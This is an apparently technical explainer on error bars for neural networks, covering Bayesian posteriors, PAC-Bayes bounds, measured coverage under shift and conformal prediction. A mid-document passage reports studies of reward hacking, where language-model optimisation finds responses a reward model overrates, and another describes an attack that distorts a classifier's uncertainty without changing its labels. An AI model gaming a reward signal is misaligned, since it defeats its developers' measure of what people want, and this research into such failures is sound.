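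A large neural network can represent curves much more complicated than x², so this mistake is unlikely. Its noise model can still be wrong, for example if it treats errors in radiologists' labels as independent when one radiologist labelled all the difficult scans.

### When there are too many parameters

Freedman's *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (1999) showed that the theorem can fail even when the model is correct and the truth is drawn from the prior. He considered an infinite list of unknown numbers, each observed with independent normal noise of variance 1/n, and a prior under which numbers further down the list are likely to be closer to zero. He then took the total squared distance between the true list and its posterior mean, and compared its distribution under the posterior with its distribution when the experiment is repeated with the true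 list fixed.

For almost every list drawn from the prior, these two distributions do not converge to each other as the sample grows. At some sample sizes, the actual distances are many posterior standard deviations larger than the posterior predicts, and at others they are smaller by as much. A 95% credible region based on this distance therefore has coverage near zero at some sample sizes and near 100% at others, although its coverage averaged over the prior is still 95%. This result applies to the list as a whole, and the usual theorem still holds for any fixed, finite part of it.

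Freedman calls this a "sad lesson for inference" and says that similar conclusions apply to models with a large but finite number of parameters. In his main example, most of the difficulties already appear with about √n unknowns for n observations, such as 100 unknowns for 10,000 observations. The scale example shows why more data may not help. If the technician tests more scales but takes only one reading from each, the number of unknowns grows as fast as the data, and coverage for a scale with an offset of 3 stays at 41%.

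The problem there is bias towards the prior. According to *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein -- von Mises Theorem* (2019), credible sets become unreliable when the squared bias exceeds the variance of the estimate. For an offset of 3 and one reading, the squared bias is 2.25 and the variance is 0.25.

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) disputes Freedman's pessimism by proving that suitably enlarged credible sets can be valid confidence sets in large samples, even with infinitely many parameters. But this still requires conditions on the model and prior, and a proof that the enlargement is sufficient.

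Neural networks violate several conditions of the classical theorem. They often have far more weights than training examples, and the weights are not identifiable. Swapping hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, as does multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. The Fisher information is therefore zero along the direction of this rescaling, and the posterior over the weights need not approach a normal distribution. This means the classical theorem cannot justify the intervals for predictions, although the lack of identifiability does not make them wrong, because the equivalent weights give the same predictions.

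### Sampling the posterior of real networks

Experiments can test whether a more accurate posterior gives better error bars in practice. The best-known attempt, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the exact posterior if run for long enough. Each sample for the CIFAR-10 images required about 70,000 gradient calculations over the whole training set. The researchers ran three independent chains of samples on 512 specialised processors. The computation equalled more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

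On familiar test images, the sampled network was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks and gave the correct class higher probability, with similar calibration. On images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, the sampled network was the worst of the methods tested. At high levels of corruption, even a single ordinary network did better. Deep ensembles were consistently more robust, although they approximate the posterior only roughly. Getting closer to the posterior therefore does not always improve predictions.

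The samples may not have come from the exact posterior. The three chains largely agreed on predictions for ordinary test images, but clearly differed in some of the weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that the chains differed in accuracy by up to 8% on certain corruptions, noticeably more than the variation within each chain. This suggests that the chains were exploring different parts of the posterior.

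Sheinkman and Wade measured coverage directly on a known function, x² sin(10x), with 500 noisy training points. They compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a variational method that treats the weights as independent. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predicted more accurately, but its intervals for the true function were too narrow, and the problem grew worse in wider networks. In a second test, they trained on the middle of the input range and tested on the ends. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was very overconfident there, with coverage of almost zero. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the chains may have explored too little of the posterior, so these results don't establish what coverage the exact posterior would have given.

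Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, report that it now takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. The newer methods typically start several chains from separately trained networks, as in a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, a sampled network with 11.2 million weights reached 91% accuracy and gave the correct class a typical (geometric mean) probability of 77%, compared with 90% and 74% for an ensemble. Prediction still takes up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network, because each input must go through every sampled network.

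Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling is the future of Bayesian deep learning, but acknowledge that no one can guarantee convergence for large networks with a realistic amount of compute. There is therefore no proof that today's samples represent the posterior. Even an exact posterior would guarantee coverage only if the prior and model were right.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

*PAC-Bayes* theory provides a guarantee for randomly drawn networks that does not depend on a correct prior. It uses a distribution P over networks, chosen before seeing the data, and a distribution Q, chosen afterwards. These are called the prior and posterior, but Q need not be derived from P by Bayes' rule. If P is a poor choice, the guarantee is weaker but still holds.

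McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, gives the following version for losses between 0 and L_max. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ [L̂(Q) + (λL_max/n)(KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2λ))

Here L(Q) is the average loss on new cases and L̂(Q) is the average loss on the training data, both averaged over networks drawn from Q. The constant λ must be greater than 1/2 and chosen in advance. The KL term penalizes how far training has moved Q from P.

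For dropout, McAllester sets each weight to zero with probability p_d and otherwise to a trained value plus normal noise of variance 1. The prior is the same with all trained values set to zero. Both distributions use the same random masks, so these contribute nothing to the penalty. Each weight that remains contributes half its squared trained value, which gives

KL(Q ‖ P) = (1 − p_d)‖Θ‖²/2

where ‖Θ‖² is the sum of the squared trained values. A higher dropout rate reduces this penalty, but it may increase the training loss.

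Suppose a classifier has 50,000 training images, a training error of 4%, a dropout rate of 0.5 and ‖Θ‖² = 10,000. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 1.5, the bound on the error rate is 17%. If the classifier also misclassified 4% of 10,000 held-out images, a standard bound would limit its true error rate to 5.2% with the same probability. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) confirms that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. The advantage of PAC-Bayes bounds is that all the data can be used for training.

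Two newer results reduce the penalty for large models, but both still concern average loss. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) builds each weight matrix from two much narrower ones. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and an inner width of 10, the complexity term scales with about 141 instead of 1,000. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a theory designed for models with non-identifiable parameters and obtains substantially tighter bounds for ReLU networks than classical methods do.

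A bound on average loss, like marginal coverage, can hold even when the errors are concentrated in a small group of patients, so it is not an error bar for an individual input. McAllester's bound does not depend on the new input x or on the spread of the dropout predictions at x, so it is the same for an easy scan and a difficult one.

The bound also applies to the average error of random networks, as *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) explains, whereas Monte Carlo dropout combines their predictions. For classification by majority vote, *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) notes that the bound doubles. The majority can be wrong only if at least half of the networks are wrong, so a bound of 17% becomes 34%. Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout also lacks the noise that McAllester's distribution adds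 to the remaining weights. Without that noise, the KL term is generally infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

For a measurement such as tumour volume, the error may have no upper limit, so McAllester replaces all losses above L_max with L_max. A large error and a catastrophic one then count the same in the bound if both losses exceed L_max. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) allows losses with no common limit across networks, but assumes that each network's loss is bounded.

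McAllester's theorem can bound coverage if each random network produces its own interval, for example from its own noise estimate, and each interval that misses the truth counts as a loss of 1. The theorem does not bound the miss rate of "mean ± 2 spreads", because that interval depends on all the networks together and its miss rate is not an average of losses from individual networks.

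## Measured coverage on familiar, shifted and deliberately chosen inputs

In published tests of Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value anywhere from below 40% to 100% of the time, even on inputs similar to the training data. Coverage depends heavily on whether the interval includes an estimate of the noise.

### Familiar inputs

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, compared several methods on nine regression datasets, with outcomes such as house prices, concrete strength and power plant output. Each ensemble had 40 networks, and its 95% interval ran from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of their predictions. The dropout intervals used the same quantiles of the predictions from 200 passes. The table averages the results over the nine datasets and gives widths in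 standard deviations of the outcome.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest and highest | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 63% | 39%, 92% | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60% | 36%, 92% | 0.81 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 18% | 9%, 27% | 0.19 |
| Variational inference | 96% | 91%, 98% | 1.55 |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 89%, 99.9% | 1.86 |
| Linear regression | 94% | 90%, 96% | 2.23 |

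Linear regression's coverage came close to the nominal level, with the widest intervals. The dropout intervals were about 60% wider than the ensembles' but contained the true value slightly less often.

Ensembles and dropout had low coverage partly because of how Kompa and colleagues built the intervals. They used only the predictions, leaving out the noise estimate of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues and the 1/τ term of Gal and Ghahramani, but tested the intervals on noisy outcomes.

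Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) included the noise estimate when they tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. Five of the datasets come from the collection that Kompa and colleagues used. On new cases from the range of the training data, dropout and ensembles both averaged 96% coverage, and neither fell below 92% on any dataset. Kompa and colleagues had measured 40% coverage for ensembles and 43% for dropout on the power plant data.

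The two studies differ in more than the noise estimate, because Lawal and colleagues chose each network's settings by the quality of its intervals, while Kompa and colleagues chose them by prediction error. Still, the contrast in their results agrees with the song-year experiment, in which adding the noise estimate corrected the coverage of a deep ensemble. On familiar inputs, the full versions of both methods can come close to their nominal level.

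The bumper-beam simulations are deterministic, so missing noise cannot explain poor coverage on them. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* measured coverage as the share of 101 time steps at which the true displacement of one point on the beam lay within two spreads of the prediction. Over five test runs, coverage averaged 42.2% for an ensemble of ten networks and 100% for dropout with learned rates. The dropout bands were also wider, averaging 13.8 mm compared with 7.7 mm for the ensemble.

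The ensemble's coverage in the individual runs was 5%, 6%, 65%, 67% and 67%. In the two worst runs, the networks' predictions differed by only a few millimetres and shared the same error. In the other three, poor predictions from one badly trained network out of ten widened the bands to 10 or 11 mm, which accounts for much of the ensemble's coverage.

The paper reasonably concludes that engineers should not assume ensembles are the better choice, but five runs and one point on the beam cannot show that dropout is generally better calibrated. The two methods had similar coverage on familiar inputs in the studies by Kompa and colleagues and by Lawal and colleagues. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* found higher coverage for ensembles on simulated heat conduction, at 52% to 72% compared with 18% to 43% for dropout, against a target of 90%.

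### What a held-out test certifies

Counting how often intervals contain the truth on held-out cases can support a high-probability statement about the coverage of any interval method, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. Suppose the trained model and its intervals are fixed, and the test cases are independent draws from one source. Each interval then contains the truth with the same probability p, which is the model's coverage on that source, and the number of intervals that contain the truth in n cases has a binomial distribution.

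The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval for p. The lower limit is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which a result at least as bad would have that probability. If all five intervals in a test contain the truth, the lower limit solves p⁵ = 0.025, so it is 0.48.

| Intervals containing the truth | Measured coverage | 95% confidence interval for the true coverage |
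|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 47.8% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93.5% to 96.3% |
| 9,500 of 10,000 | 95% | 94.6% to 95.4% |

The crash study's five test runs contain 505 time steps, but an error at one step usually persists at the next, so the steps are not independent cases. If we count each run as one case, the dropout band contained the whole trajectory in all five. This supports a claim that it would do so for at least 48% of new designs from the same source.

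With 950 successes in 1,000 independent cases, a developer can state with 95% confidence that the model's coverage is at least 93.5%. This bound applies to training-conditional coverage and requires no assumptions about the network or the true function.

As with marginal coverage, the misses may still be concentrated in one group of patients. The developer also must not have chosen the model using the test cases. If a team tests 20 models on the same cases and reports the best one, it can correct for this by calculating each interval at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%. Certifying a very low miss rate requires far more test cases.

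The statement also applies only to the source of the test cases. In the tumour study, dropout's 66% coverage on 68 scans gives a confidence interval of 54% to 77%. That interval does not apply to Duke, which has a different value of p and where coverage was far lower. Without an assumption about how two hospitals are related, even a million test scans from one would not put a limit on the miss rate at the other.

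### How coverage changes when the inputs shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an influential early comparison under distribution shift, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on altered ones. As the alterations became stronger, every method's uncertainty estimates got worse, but deep ensembles held up best.

Kompa and colleagues used the predictions from that study to measure coverage. For each image, they added labels to a set, most probable first, until the probabilities totalled at least 95%. They then counted how often the set contained the right label. The alterations were 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five levels of intensity. The table gives coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

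| Method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 96% (1.3) | 82% (1.8) | 95% (11) | 85% (81) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99% (1.6) | 89% (2.3) | 96% (13) | 86% (88) |
| Ensemble | 99% (1.5) | 91% (2.4) | 97% (13) | 92% (105) |

The prediction sets grew on corrupted images, so the methods' uncertainty estimates reflected some of the added difficulty. Coverage still fell below 95%, even when the average set contained over 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

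Coverage fell much further on rotated handwritten digits. It was above 99.8% for both methods on upright digits, but averaged 52% for ensembles and 55% for dropout over rotations of 15 to 180 degrees. This test is somewhat unfair, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Still, the average prediction set contained only about two of the ten digits.

Lawal and colleagues used shifts that an engineer might meet. Under a *soft* shift, most test cases came from one end of the training range, such as the warmer days at a power plant. Under a *hard* shift, five of the datasets had test cases entirely outside the training range, such as concrete older than any in the training data. In the other two, the test cases came from an unfamiliar type of engine fault and from a pollution sensor's first winter.

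| | Familiar inputs | Soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |

Under soft shift, coverage dropped more in some groups than the averages indicate, often in those furthest from most of the training data. Under hard shift, the ensemble's typical error was about seven times as large as on familiar inputs. Its intervals still tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were too narrow overall. None of the 11 methods that always returned an interval averaged more than 75% coverage under hard shift. Three of the 11 were conformal methods, whose guarantee does not apply to shifted data.

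A developer may get little warning that coverage has fallen, as the pollution sensor shows. The networks learned to convert the sensor's signals into a carbon monoxide level, using data from before December. On held-out hours from that period, each of the four methods examined in detail had coverage between 93% and 97%. From December to March, the ensemble's monthly coverage was between 77% and 84%. At most 1.6% of winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input. But the relation between the signals and the gas had changed, and a developer can't detect that without new reference measurements.

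Tuning on familiar data did not help with hard shifts. Lawal and colleagues compared tuned settings with the defaults for eight methods. Gains on familiar validation data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with gains on familiar test data, but only 0.04 with gains under hard shift.

### Classifiers far from their training data

Ideally, a classifier would become less certain as an input moved further from its training data. Ulmer and Cinà (2021) prove in *Know Your Limits* that the usual uncertainty scores for ReLU classifiers eventually stop changing as that distance grows. An extreme input can occur by accident, for example if a clinic enters a blood value in the wrong unit and makes it 1,000 times too large.

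The proof builds on earlier work by Hein and colleagues. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region its raw outputs are linear functions of the input. If one input feature t increases without limit while the others stay fixed, the input moves along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the input cannot return to one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.

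In this last region, the raw output for class c is v_c·t plus a constant. The softmax depends only on the differences between raw outputs. If the slopes v_c all differ, these differences grow without limit as t increases, and the probability of the class with the largest slope approaches 1. With two classes, slopes of 0.5 and 0.2 and equal constants, the probability of the first class is 95% at t = 10 and 99.99% at t = 30, even if no training example had t above 1.

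The same argument applies to each network in an ensemble and to each dropout pass. Each one's probabilities approach fixed values, so any score calculated from them does too. Ulmer and Cinà prove this for the highest average probability, the variance between the networks' probabilities, the entropy of the average probabilities and the mutual information.

The fixed value can be an uncertain one. Suppose that, far from the data, three of five networks assign probability 1 to class 1 and the other two assign probability 1 to class 2. The average probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the mutual information stays at 0.97 bits however far the input moves, which is a clear warning. If all five networks assign probability 1 to class 1, the mutual information is zero and there is no warning. Which case occurs depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate.

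The theorem assumes that, in the final region, every raw output depends on every input feature. Ulmer and Cinà expect violations to be uncommon, and found them at about 6% of the points in one example. The proof also covers only changes to one feature at a time, in the limit as that feature becomes extreme, so it has little bearing on images, whose pixel values are bounded. On a small two-dimensional dataset, however, the uncertainty from both ordinary ensembles and dropout was constant over large open areas.

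Regression networks have no softmax to saturate. Far from the data, the predictions of ReLU networks follow straight lines, so an ensemble's spread grows in proportion to distance if its members' lines have different slopes. But the true function need not be linear. In one of the datasets that Lawal and colleagues tested, a yacht's resistance rises steeply above the speeds in the training data, and the median prediction error across methods at those higher speeds was 70 times the error on familiar inputs.

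### Inputs that a search selects

Coverage can also fall sharply when the source of the inputs hasn't shifted, if someone uses the predictions to choose among the inputs. Suppose a company predicts the strength of 100 candidate alloys that are all equally strong. The prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each interval is the prediction ± 1.96σ. These intervals are calibrated, so on average 95 of the 100 contain the alloy's true strength.

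The company then makes the alloy with the highest predicted strength. Because all the alloys are equally strong, this is the one with the largest positive error. Its interval contains the true strength only if none of the 100 errors exceeds 1.96σ, which has probability 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. With 1,000 candidates, the probability is practically zero. The effect is weaker if the alloys differ in strength, because the highest prediction then partly reflects a stronger alloy.

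The same problem arises in training language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which responses people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. *Reward hacking* occurs when this process finds responses that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model must be reliable on the responses explored during optimisation, as well as accurate on existing preference data.

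An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied two cautious ways to use one. The first subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average reward, and the second scores each response by the lowest reward any member gives it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why averaging helps. If the averaged reward is close to the true reward on the original model's responses, improvements in one carry over to the other.

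In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested ensembles of reward models both during training and when choosing among finished responses. They found that optimising for one reward model did not improve the score from another trained on the same data. The workshop version, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, reports that even choosing the best of several responses favours those on which reward models are more likely to disagree. In these cases, the spread in the models' scores is useful for judging the risk of optimising for a single reward model.

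Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members differed from the start of pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. But they did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of response. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the same warning about unfamiliar responses. A penalty for disagreement has no effect on a response that every member overrates equally.

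Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how shared errors affect both the average and the disagreement. Suppose J reward models each have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the averaged error = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J

expected disagreement = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J

With four models and σ = 1, the ensemble has an error variance of 0.25 and a disagreement of 0.75 if the models' errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.93 and the disagreement falls to 0.08. The ensemble is then much less accurate, but someone who used disagreement to estimate its error would conclude that it had become more accurate.

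Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the score of the selected response is overestimated when a search picks the highest-scoring of K responses. If the averaged errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v ln K). For v = 1, this bound is 2.1 with 10 responses and 3.7 with 1,000. Adding models reduces v only to the extent that their errors cancel.

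In their measurements on real reward models, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. They measured the errors against another reward model's scores, so errors in those scores also affect the estimate.

A test on school mathematics problems checked the chosen answers against exact solutions instead. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and reward models chose one. About 37% of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, but choosing by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer on only 10% of the problems. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average result for single reward models (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). More elaborate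 ways of combining the five scores did not clearly improve on the plain average.

Afrin and Shihab also derive a bound, which holds with a stated probability, on the quality lost in such a search. It requires pairs of responses scored by two measures of true quality whose errors are uncorrelated. With the 80 pairs available, the bound was valid but too loose to exclude any possible loss. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

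Selection is also a concern in *model-based reinforcement learning*, where a program learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses ensembles of five to ten networks for these predictions and reports no appreciable benefit from more than ten. A planner that compares thousands of plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward selects for optimistic errors, as the alloy company does. A bad choice made while exploring at least produces new data for correcting the model, but when the plan controls a real vehicle, the first error may do too much damage.

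### Inputs that an attacker alters

An attacker can deliberately select for errors. Most research on such attacks concerns changes to an input that make a classifier predict the wrong label. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) instead changed the uncertainty and left the predicted labels alone. After very small changes to the images, the networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

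The attack worked on softmax scores, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, so averaging over several networks was not a sufficient defence. One version required no knowledge of the network under attack. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack, because it does not change the predicted labels.

This attack distorts the ranking of cases by uncertainty as well as the size of the error bars. Suppose a hospital sends the least certain tenth of its scans to a specialist. After the attack, the specialist would mostly see scans that the network had classified correctly, while misclassified scans would be treated as routine. The hospital could not have predicted this from its earlier test on unaltered scans, however many scans it had tested.

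## Guarantees from held-out data: conformal prediction and its relatives

Split conformal prediction can use the spread of an ensemble or of a set of dropout passes to build an interval with guaranteed coverage. It replaces the factor 2 in "mean ± 2 spreads" with a factor calculated from errors on *calibration data*, which are labelled examples held out from training. The method requires no change to the network.

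### From spread to interval

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, list the variance across an ensemble and the variance across dropout passes among the measures of uncertainty that the method can use. Suppose a hospital has a trained ensemble and 99 calibration scans with known tumour volumes, and wants a miss rate of at most α = 0.05. The procedure is:

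1. For each calibration scan, compute the prediction μ(x) and the spread.
2. Divide the actual error by the spread to get the score |y − μ(x)| / spread(x).
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. Call this score q.
4. For a new scan, report the interval μ(x) ± q · spread(x).

The table shows some of the 99 scans with invented numbers, in order of score. Volumes are in cm³.

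| Rank of score | Prediction | Spread | True volume | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 94 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 95 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 96 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 36.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 99 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 2.4 | 12.0 |

The factor q is therefore 5.2. For the earlier scan with a mean of 12.0 and a spread of 0.5, the interval runs from 9.4 to 14.6 instead of from 11 to 13 cm³.

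The scores use the true volumes, so they include noise in the labels and errors that all the networks share. The spread measures neither, but the factor q allows for both. If an ensemble's intervals are too wide, as in Yang and Yee's missile study, q is small and the intervals shrink. The score is infinite if all the networks agree exactly and are wrong. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (Matlia, Moya and Lin, 2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to every spread.

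### The rank proof

The interval contains the true volume exactly when the new scan's score is at most q, because |y − μ(x)| ≤ q · spread(x) and |y − μ(x)| / spread(x) ≤ q are the same inequality. We can't compute the new score without the true volume, but we can work out the probability that the score is at most q.

If the new scan and the 99 calibration scans are exchangeable, so are their 100 scores. Assuming no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The new score is at most the 95th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, which happens with probability 95%. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and without ties it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

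The proof makes no assumptions about the network, the noise or the distribution of the errors. It holds for any number of calibration scans, but a finite interval with a very low miss rate requires many scans. With 99 scans, the largest score gives 99% coverage. For 99.9%, k would be 100, and since there is no 100th score, the interval has to be infinitely long.

The calculation must treat calibration scans and new scans the same way. It can use random dropout masks if every scan gets fresh masks by the same procedure. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2023) also combines dropout with conformal prediction, but its algorithm, as written, computes the calibration scores with the ordinary network and uses dropout passes only at the prediction stage. The rank proof does not cover this version because the new scores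 come from a different function than the calibration scores. Running the dropout passes on the calibration data as well would fix this.

Exchangeability also determines what counts as one calibration example. Errors at neighbouring points of a curve are often similar, as in the crash study. Matlia and colleagues, who use ensembles to predict whole curves, therefore treat each curve as one example and allow any dependence within it. They prove that the expected share of points inside the intervals is at least about (1 − α)K/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration curves. For α = 0.05, this bound is 94% with 100 curves but only 79% with five, and recording more time steps per curve does not raise it. The bound applies to the average share of points, so the intervals may still miss part of most curves.

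### A worthless spread costs width

The rank proof does not require the spread to be related to the error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 cm³, while a coin toss sets the "spread" of each scan to 0.1 or 1. With a large calibration set, q is about 16.4. Half the scans get an interval of ± 1.64 cm³, which contains the truth 90% of the time, and the other half get ± 16.4 cm³, which almost always contains it. Average coverage is 95%, as guaranteed. But an interval of ± 1.96 cm³ for every scan would also have achieved 95%, so using the uninformative spread makes the intervals 4.6 times as long on average.

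A spread that ranks cases well instead makes the intervals narrow where errors are small. Both methods often rank cases well, so they contribute the ranking to a conformal interval, while the calibration data supply the scale.

A better conformal score can shrink a classifier's prediction sets. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two images with top softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.998. The network ranked the correct label first for one image and 27th for the other, so the softmax scores hardly distinguished an easy case from a hard one. A measure based on the raw outputs before the softmax separated them clearly, at 32.5 and 14.1. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, rescaling a common conformal score with this measure reduced the average prediction set at 95% coverage from 8.2 labels to 6.2,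 without changing the coverage. At 90% coverage, the rescaling made no difference to the average size.

For numerical predictions, Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer to start from quantiles rather than a spread. A network can learn to output a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome, and calibration then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount. Angelopoulos and Bates argue that a spread has no particular relation to the quantiles of the outcome, so a multiple of it that works for 80% intervals may work badly for 99% intervals. Both approaches have the same coverage guarantee.

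### The coverage of one predictor

The rank proof gives marginal coverage, but we can also calculate training-conditional coverage. With independent data and no ties, the coverage of one calibrated predictor follows a known distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down

We can see why by replacing each score with the share of all scores in the source that are smaller. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The predictor's coverage is the share for q, so it behaves like the k-th smallest of n numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, which has this Beta distribution. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) emphasises that the distribution depends only on the nominal miss rate and the number of calibration examples. It is therefore the same however good the network is.

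For 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. According to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), about 96% of the probability lies between 88% and 92%. Coverage is at least 88.4% with probability 95%, whereas Vovk's simpler bound gives 86.1%. The standard deviation is 3.0 points with 100 calibration examples and 0.3 with 10,000.

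A user who wants at least 90% coverage with 95% probability can choose a slightly larger factor. With 1,000 examples, this means taking the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, give the general rule. Let ε be the largest acceptable miss rate. The procedure may leave m calibration examples outside their sets if

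P[Binomial(n, ε) ≤ m] < δ

For n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the largest permitted m is 84. For a classifier, the rule determines a threshold, and the set contains every label whose predicted probability exceeds it. Only the threshold depends on the calibration data, so the bound is tight even though the network has millions of weights. Park and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier, a network that tracks objects in video and a model of a simulated running robot. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution in reverse, to find how many calibration examples a given confidence level requires.

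The calculation is simplest if q is the largest score, so that m = 0. Consider the score that a share ε of all new cases would exceed. The miss rate is above ε only if all n calibration scores lie below that value, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% gives the number of examples needed for 99% confidence:

| Largest acceptable miss rate | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 459 |
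| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.0001% | about 4.6 million |

Marginal coverage of 99% needs only 99 calibration examples, but it is a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over calibration sets. With 99 examples, 37% of calibration sets produce a predictor whose coverage is below 99%. Every interval also depends on the largest calibration score, so one mislabeled scan can make all of them very wide.

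### Bounding other losses

An interval either contains the truth or misses it, but many errors vary in size. For example, a segmentation network that misses 2% of a tumour's voxels makes a smaller error than one that misses half. Suppose the network marks a voxel as tumour if its score exceeds a threshold, and the loss is the share of tumour voxels it fails to mark. Lowering the threshold reduces this loss, but the network then marks more healthy tissue as tumour.

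*Conformal risk control* chooses the threshold so that the expected loss on a new scan is at most α. For a loss between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and Bates require the average loss on the n calibration scans to be at most α − (1 − α)/n, which is 0.0991 for 1,000 scans and α = 0.1. The loss must also never rise when the marked region grows. Like marginal coverage, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

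The method of *Learn then Test* (2021) gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the loss may rise or fall with the threshold. An example is the share of marked voxels that are healthy. Angelopoulos and Bates describe three steps:

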